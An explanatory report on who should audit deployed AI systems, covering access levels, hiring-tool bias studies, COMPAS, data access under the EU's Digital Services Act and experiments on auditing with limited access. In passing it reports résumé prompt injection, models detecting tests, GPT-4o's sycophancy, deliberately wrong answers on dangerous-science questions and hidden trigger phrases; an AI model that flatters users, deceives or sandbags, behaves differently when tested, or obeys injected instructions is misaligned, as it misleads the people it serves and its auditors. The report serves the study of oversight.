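# Who should check AI systems in use: independent researchers, auditors and a specialised agency

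## Who could check an AI system already in use, and what would they check?

Employers, hospitals and banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people, and the companies that build and run these systems do most of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders examine consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains more rigorously than they examine AI. Outsiders could do more of the checking, but it includes very different jobs, from reading a contract to trying to make a program help with a cyberattack, and few organisations can do all of them.

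Here, an evaluation is a test of what an AI program does or can do, with or without a pass mark. Verification means using evidence the company does not control to check whether a claim about AI is true or whether a product meets a rule. An audit is a verification against stated criteria that ends in a reported judgement. A company that runs its own test and publishes the score has done an evaluation, but the score is unverified until someone checks it against evidence from outside the company's control.

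### A model is only part of a system

A model is a trained AI program. A large language model (LLM), for example, learns from vast amounts of text and then writes text in reply to instructions. An AI system is a model together with the software, instructions and safeguards around it and the setting where people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has run on several models, including GPT-4o.

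Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that reads résumés and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The vendor rents an LLM from a large AI laboratory, writes instructions describing a good candidate, and adds a database, a login page and a chatbot for applicants. A developer builds a model or a system, so the laboratory and the vendor are both developers. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Any of the three could cause an unfair rejection.

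An AI system's decisions depend heavily on the parts around the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four LLMs 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs and asked for verdicts in six formats, including shortlist-or-reject, a score out of 100 and a choice between two candidates. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the same model still shortlisted it every time when asked for a yes or no. In head-to-head comparisons, two of the four models picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate's résumé came first. An employer would get different shortlists from the same model depending on how the vendor had phrased the question, which is why Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system.

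A system can also pass its tests before release and then fail in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o after the new version did well in standard tests and a small group of trial users liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Within days the model was clearly telling users what they wanted to hear, even fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had no release test for this tendency, known as sycophancy. It patched the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began withdrawing the update on the Monday. People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

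There are more general reasons to expect such surprises. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs. And some models can detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use.

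The hiring tool could have all of these problems, as well as more ordinary ones. An employer may use a product to hire nurses when the vendor tested it only on office jobs. The vendor may let the tool email candidates or look them up online, and each new connection gives errors and attackers another way in. Applicants may hide instructions to the AI in their résumés. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time in the worst case. They also found that separating résumé text from the system's own instructions, with explicit rules about who may change what, could reduce that rate to below 6%.

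Updates can also change how a system makes decisions. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. A vendor that switched models but kept the same pass mark could therefore change who gets an interview without changing any hiring rules. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

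### What there is to check in a hiring tool

The most obvious check is whether the tool treats groups of applicants differently. A common test is the four-fifths rule, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 50 in every 100 men pass the screen, at least 40 in every 100 women must pass.

Another method is to test models with matched pairs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants who differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans, and asked whether to call each applicant back. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap the other way, of up to 3.01 points, so the direction of bias can change when a vendor updates its model. An average can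 also hide large gaps in individual cases. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames linked to protected castes and tribes in India, yet one model scored two résumés 55 and 78 when only the surname differed. They picked out that pair after the fact, so it shows that such gaps occur but not how often. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large seller of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminate.

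Someone can also check whether a vendor's claims about its product are true. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited makers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes one provider that had launched its tool without any planned test of accuracy and relied on its being "at least better than random". Other vendors tested for bias using guesses about applicants' gender and ethnicity, often based on their names. The ICO judged those guesses too inaccurate for the purpose. Such a vendor could truthfully claim to have tested for bias, but an employer would learn very little from that claim.

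Hiring tools hold a lot of personal data, so their security also needs checking, though a security fault may have nothing to do with the AI. More than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through a site called McHire, where applicants talk to a chatbot made by the firm Paradox.ai, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the site's administrative side with the password "123456", a weakness that testing the chatbot's language model would not have revealed. From there they could reach 64 million records, with names, email addresses and phone numbers, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Paradox.ai acknowledged the findings. McDonald's said that the researchers had viewed only five records and that Paradox.ai had fixed the problem the same day, according to Communications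 of the ACM.

An auditor can check the vendor's procedures by reading policies and contracts and interviewing staff, which is mainly how the ICO worked. One organisation that built a database of potential candidates told the public that it kept profiles for a year. But it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. No experiment on the tool's scores would have revealed this. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. Its audits left out generative AI, which writes text or makes images, so they did not cover tools that work like the one in the example.

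The last thing to check is whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities. The LLM that ranks résumés may also be able to help someone break into computer networks or work towards a biological weapon. The hiring vendor has little reason to look for such abilities and probably no staff who could. They are a matter for the laboratory that trained the model, and the same model may be used in thousands of unrelated products.

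### Who could do the checking

Six kinds of verifier come up repeatedly in proposals for checking AI. They differ mainly in who sends them and whom they answer to.

| Verifier | What it is | What it might do with the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The developer or deployer, testing its own product | Compare pass rates between groups before each update |
| Hired auditor | An outside organisation that examines a company under a contract with that company | Test the vendor's claims about accuracy and report on them |
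| Publicly appointed auditor | An outside organisation that a public body selects | Examine the vendor on a regulator's instructions |
| Independent researcher | An academic, journalist or non-profit investigator who chooses the question and takes no money from the company under examination | Send in matched résumés and publish the results |
| Specialised AI agency | A public body whose main task is AI and which tests systems, sets rules for testing or enforces them | Probe the underlying model for dangerous abilities |
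| Sector agency | A public body that regulates one field, such as medicines, road vehicles or employment, including the AI in it | Investigate a complaint of discrimination |

Some arrangements can involve more than one group on this list. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a period, with access close to an employee's. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private or non-profit body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Independent researchers may need a safe harbour, which is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Without one, a researcher who tests someone else's login page takes a legal risk.

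Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drawing on auditing in nine industries, compare auditors on four qualities:

- **Independence** is freedom from conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when the company selects or pays its auditor, together with a commitment to the public interest.
- **Resources** are staff, money and computing power, and the flexibility to move them where the work is.
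- **Competence** is skill and experience in the particular kind of audit.
- **Access** is how far the auditor can get at the evidence, whether that is data, technology, offices or staff.

It is hard to find a checker with expertise, access, independence and legal power. The vendor's own engineers know the product and can open any file, but their employer wants to sell it. A university researcher has no such tie, but may have nothing to work with except the form that applicants fill in. A public body may have legal power to demand documents but no staff who can understand them. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, warns that demand for auditors who are both qualified and strictly independent could exceed the supply. The AI company Anthropic had told the agency that talent was concentrated inside private laboratories.

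A government can gain expertise by hiring specialists, and a law can require a company to open its files. Auditors can also lose their independence. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they do consulting work at the same time.

### The steps of an audit, and what an auditor can see

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into three steps: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence according to them, and judging that evidence and writing the report. For the hiring tool, the first step might mean deciding to compare callback rates by race and setting how large a gap is too large. The second might mean running thousands of matched résumés through the tool or pulling the records of past decisions. Whoever judges the evidence then decides whether the result is acceptable.

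Several organisations could share this work. A public agency could write the test, the vendor could run it on its own records, and an outside auditor could inspect a sample of those records and reach the verdict. Splitting the work matters because each step gives whoever does it some power over the result. For example, whoever chooses the standard may decide the outcome before any results are collected. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo is statistically solid, but under the four-fifths rule a gap of that size counts as a failure only if the favoured group's callback rate is below about 11%.

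What the evidence can show depends on the verifier's access to the system, which auditors describe with three terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, a verifier can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as when a researcher submits résumés and reads the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum an auditor should have, because it provides direct evidence about the actual system and an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly.

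With white-box access, the verifier can examine the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and follow the calculations it makes on a particular text. The verifier can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. It might include the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", so that an auditor could tell a narrow rejection from a clear one.

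*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, training data, details of deployment and the results of the company's own tests. For the hiring tool, this would include the vendor's instructions to the model and the vendor's account of how employers use the scores. An auditor could have all of this without access to the model's weights.

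A verifier's findings also depend on whether they test the whole tool or only the model inside it. A researcher who applies for jobs through the employer's website tests the whole tool. One who sends résumés straight to the laboratory's model with their own instructions, as Gao and colleagues did, learns how the model treats names but can only guess how the vendor's product treats them. The vendor often has limited access to the model too. Unless it chose a model whose weights are public, it sees only what the laboratory's interface returns, so even a fully cooperative vendor could not give an auditor white-box access.

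## What can independent researchers find, and what stands in their way?

Independent researchers who test a product without the company's permission usually have only black-box access, but they can still learn a lot because they control the inputs.

The researcher first turns a suspicion into a question they can test, such as whether a hiring tool scores women below equally qualified men. They write pairs of résumés that differ in only one detail, submit each pair several times and keep a dated record of the replies. They then compare the two groups' scores. If one group keeps scoring lower, the detail that differs is the likely cause. The researcher publishes the result, ideally with the data, so that others can check it.

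Detecting small gaps takes many résumés. Suppose the tool passes about half of all applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two separate groups, a researcher needs roughly 400 résumés in each group. A 2-point gap requires nearly 10,000 in each. Using matched pairs of résumés reduces these numbers, but an employer may still notice thousands of applications from fictitious applicants.

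### COMPAS and Gender Shades

Some audits use records of real decisions instead of invented cases. The best-known example is an audit of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request. They then searched court records for new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black people as medium or high risk, but only 23.5% of White people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of White people and 28.0% of Black people as low risk.

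Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score indicated a similar chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly. ProPublica measured how often the program flagged people who did not reoffend, and Northpointe measured how often the people it flagged did reoffend.

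A program can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's whenever two groups reoffend at different rates. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 400 in the second. Suppose that in each group the program catches 60% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who did not reoffend. In the second it flags 400 people, 160 of them wrongly, which is 27% of those who did not reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved that no imperfect program can avoid this kind of conflict when the groups' reoffending rates differ.

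The audit had found a real difference but could not settle which kind of fairness courts should require. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, provided they received written warnings about its limits.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) led to clearer improvements. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. The rate for lighter-skinned men was never above 0.8%.

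Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that being named publicly pushes a company to act, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, it is unclear whether they were improving too. A company can also do better on a published set of photographs without improving as much elsewhere.

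### Two audits from 2025

Outsiders can now run similar tests on AI products with millions of users. In December 2025 the non-profits Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published a test of Instacart, a US grocery delivery service that owned an AI pricing company. They had 437 volunteers put the same items from the same shops into their online baskets at the same time, so ordinary price changes during the day could not explain any differences. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said it varied prices at random and did not use personal data. The volunteers could not check this from their baskets. Instacart ended its own price tests later that month.

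For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, so they are not neutral judges. But few other organisations could have supplied graders who knew the news in 14 languages.

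### Terms of service, account bans and the safe harbour proposal

Many AI companies forbid users to do things that researchers need to do. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it to, and to the company that can look just like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that companies often claim to support outside research without saying which tests would break their rules. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) They also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, but that many researchers still hesitated to test its products.

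Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users in its terms that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Such a term can put copyright researchers at risk, because they have to test whether the generator reproduces protected images. In the US, they may also face claims for breach of contract or for getting around technical controls, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). The Supreme Court narrowed the main US computer-crime law in 2021, but NTIA notes that this did not fully remove researchers' fears.

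Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not ban their accounts for such work. Because criminals could call themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet applicants. They also suggested that banned researchers should have a proper way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

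Efforts to remove these obstacles have been piecemeal. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. US copyright law forbids breaking digital locks, and in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to make an exception for research on AI bias and similar faults, partly because most of the obstacles came from companies' terms and account controls. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse, which could otherwise be a criminal offence.

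### Access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone further for the largest online services. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire outside auditors every year. Article 40 also requires them to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes for getting this data.

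| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | What anyone can see on the service, such as public posts | Data the company keeps to itself, such as reports from users |
| Who qualifies | Researchers free of commercial interests who disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it for their study | Researchers who meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and will publish their results free of charge |
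| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the EU country where the company is based |
| Open since | 2023 | October 2025 |

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers who used the public route. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe how X handled researchers' applications. For the first five months it had no process for assessing them and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It steered rejected researchers towards paid access, which cost at least $5,000 a month for similar data.

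X's terms also banned researchers from scraping public posts, or collecting them automatically. The Commission ruled that such a ban contradicts Article 40. The ruling in effect protects researchers who meet the conditions from one kind of legal threat. X can still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher would then have to show that they qualify.

Researchers' access varies a lot between companies. X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to a conference report on Snurblog. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. X has been fined €120 million, but the fine may not stand. The US government is joining X's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

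Delay can also prevent a study. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, and Democracy Reporting International went to court to get data from X about an election. Once the election was over, their request lapsed and the court had only the legal costs left to decide.

Access to non-public data has been even slower. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Much of the work falls on Ireland's media regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

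In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team was refused data to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied in October 2025, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They worked full time at Dutch universities but had not proved that they were qualified researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also not explained in enough detail why they needed the data, or shown that they could keep it secure, though their plans followed the standards that had won them research grants.

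Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, and they accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advise future applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Small universities and non-profits will find that hard, and non-profits that are not research organisations cannot use this route.

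The Act now covers ChatGPT, one of the most widely used AI systems, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, which puts the total number of designated services at 28, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers will then have a right to request data about ChatGPT, but not about a hiring tool or a hospital's diagnostic software.

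### Cost, changing models and company credits

Researchers who have legal protection and data still need money, computing power and a stable product to test. Companies often change their models during a study. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. A researcher who collected answers over those months without recording the version would have mixed results from two quite different models.

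Many researchers rely on free credits from AI companies to pay for their tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined the terms of the programmes that supported a group of African projects. No programme offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones published its rules on what researchers may publish. A team whose results embarrass a company might therefore have to ask that company for more credits. Adan and colleagues do not document a company punishing anyone for such results, but a team could soften its conclusions without being asked.

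The paper that sets out the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy, independence) mainly argues that designing a test and controlling the resources it needs are separate powers. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access. The framework covers who holds these two powers and on what terms, whether the resources are good enough for the job, and whether the evaluators could choose their targets, publish and carry on without anyone's approval.

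Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or part of the design. In one of these, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but a team in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware did not keep the African hospitals out of this work.

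In five more projects, African teams led the design but did not control any infrastructure, though two of these were reviews that did not involve running models. One of the five, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. It used free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked at OpenAI.

The African teams in the last three projects had at least some control over both, and two of these projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. One was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors. A charitable grant paid for that time. No project with design authority alone rose above partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also count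 a grant as the team's own while it lasts, although grants run out too.

The same split appears among governments. Adan and colleagues classified the roles that ten members of an international network of government AI safety institutes played in three joint tests in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In the third test, Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and led the analysis. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the scoring.

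Lack of money does not fully explain this, because the public record does not show Canada running any models either. Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, which may leave out some of what participants did. Canada or Kenya may also have chosen their roles.

### What researchers cannot be relied on to do

Researchers tend to study the systems they can access. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. A private employer's hiring tool leaves no public record, and a rejected applicant may never see a score. Nobody assigns researchers to the products most likely to cause harm, so a dangerous but obscure system could go unexamined for years while dozens of teams test ChatGPT.

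Independent researchers also have no power to make a company hand over evidence or fix a fault. ProPublica got the COMPAS risk scores from the county, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept the formula secret. Instacart stopped its price tests after bad publicity, but Amazon responded to *Actionable Auditing* by disputing its method.

Journals, newspapers and funders also reward striking results, and a researcher who finds no bias may have trouble publishing that result. The first version of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's paper reported a much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version of GPT-4 usually answered "prime" and the newer one usually answered "not prime", so the test mostly measured a change in the models' default guess.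 The drop to 51% came from a later version of the paper, which included numbers that were not prime.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake too. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but barely changed the gap in wrongful flags that had made headlines. Barenstein could check the data because ProPublica had published it, though it took three years for anyone to report the mistake.

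## How much access does each kind of check need?

Some checks need many outputs but no access to the model's internals. Suppose the hiring tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women, and an auditor wants to find out whether the rates differ. The auditor first decides how often the test may go wrong, usually choosing a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test would then give a false alarm one time in twenty if there were no real gap, and would detect a real gap of this size four times in five.

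The number of applicants the auditor needs in each group, n, is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values in statistical tables for a 5% level and 80% power. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add 1.96 and 0.84 to get 2.80, and square it to get 7.84.
2. Work out how much each pass rate varies by chance. For men this is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, and for women 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which makes 0.4975 together.
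3. Square the gap: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
4. Multiply 7.84 by 0.4975 and divide by 0.0025, which gives about 1,560.

The auditor therefore needs about 1,560 men and 1,560 women. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, uses a slightly different formula that gives about 1,565. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many applicants.

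An employer with 500 applicants a year from each group would have to wait three years for enough decisions, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. A vendor with hundreds of customers could collect that many decisions in days, and a researcher could test the tool with invented applicants. The tool in this example would still pass the four-fifths rule, because the lower selection rate, 45%, is nine tenths of the higher one, 50%.

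### Can an auditor trade access for data?

Auditors and companies mostly argue about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or more computing power could make up for less access. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor should find out, such as the gap between two groups.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does it.
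3. Build a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes in what an auditor could see and produces an estimate, and it learns from examples whose correct answers the researchers know.
4. List the resources to vary. Goyal and colleagues varied access to the model's internals, the amount of data and the size of the probe, which represents the auditor's computing power.
5. Train and score the probe with every combination of these resources.
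6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a poor design does not make a resource look useless.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that reach the same score, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects "much data, little access" with "little data, much access", an auditor can trade one for the other.

Only a researcher with full access and the correct answers can use this method. It can help a regulator decide what auditors should receive, but it cannot be used to audit a product. Goyal and colleagues applied it to three tasks.

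| | Fairness gaps | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the company report the model's real answer to a query, or its answer to a different one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four LLMs: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
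| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Score | MAE | AUROC | AUROC |

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here yes or no. A neural network passes its input through a series of hidden layers before it produces an answer. With the least access, the probe received only that answer. With more access, it received the raw score behind a classifier's answer or the probabilities an LLM assigned to its words. With still more, it received the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

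Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the auditor's estimates and the truth. If two tools have true gaps of 10 and 4 percentage points and the auditor estimates 13 and 3, the errors are 3 points and 1 point, so the MAE is 2 points, or 0.02. Area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a probe distinguishes two things. For lies, it is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

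### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

Data mattered more than access for estimating fairness gaps. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries cut the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. Larger probes also helped, mainly when they had plenty of data.

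These probes used at most 100 queries per estimate, far fewer than the 3,120 applicants in the hiring example. But the researchers had first trained them on 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps. An auditor with a single hiring tool has no comparable set of classifiers for training a probe.

The swapped-answer task simulated a company that cheats. In a hiring audit, for example, the auditor submits one applicant and the company reports the model's prediction for a similar applicant, which could make a biased tool look fair. A probe given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably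 because it still held traces of the input the model had actually processed. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an early version of this test, Goyal and colleagues swapped in the most similar input with the opposite answer. The model was usually unsure about such inputs, so the raw score alone revealed the cheating almost every time. They then chose substitutes about which the model was equally confident, which made the cheating much harder to detect.

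An outsider can learn more from text replies than from yes-or-no answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a related form of cheating, in which a company sells access to one LLM but answers with another, such as a smaller model from the same family. A company could do this for only some requests, and no single reply would reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes testing a batch of replies by measuring how surprising each one would be if the advertised model had written it. An honest change of settings shifts the whole batch together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that remain unusual. The auditor must be able to score text with the advertised model, which is easiest when its weights are public, but doesn't need to see inside the seller's system.

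### Lie detection

For the lie detection task, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from LLMs. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and separate instructions told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one transcript, Llama had orders to lie and said that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROC scores for the four models with the largest probes:

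| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. The other five layers added very little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Computing power was not much of an obstacle, since recording the internals of all four models for these transcripts took only about 2.4 hours of processor time. Getting permission would be harder for a closed model.

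The benefit also varied between models. With somewhat smaller probes and only the reply text, the score was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The scores fell sharply when the models lied in ways the probes had not been trained on. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a user with a stated harmful purpose asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous science, and the model deliberately chose a wrong answer. On these lies, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. They scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56, with only the text and the word probabilities.

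The probes may have partly learned to recognise when a model had been ordered to lie, which would not help them detect lies that arise in other ways. Training on more data of the same kind made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new lies. An auditor who tested a lie detector only on familiar lies could therefore trust it far too much.

There are other reasons not to turn these numbers directly into rules. The classifiers for the fairness and swapped-answer tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and were trained on artificial data. The four LLMs were real, but all have public weights, and the transcripts came from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or company documents, or let the auditor retrain a model. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources.

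### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their argument is largely about rare failures, which averages do not reveal. An LLM accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, and an auditor can try only a tiny share of them. Some faults appear on very few inputs, such as those containing a hidden trigger phrase that changes how the model behaves. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but failing to find one does not prove that the model has no faults.

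With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also test parts of a system separately. For example, if a hiring chatbot never insults applicants, an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model avoids insults or a filter blocks them. The difference matters because the vendor might later remove the filter.

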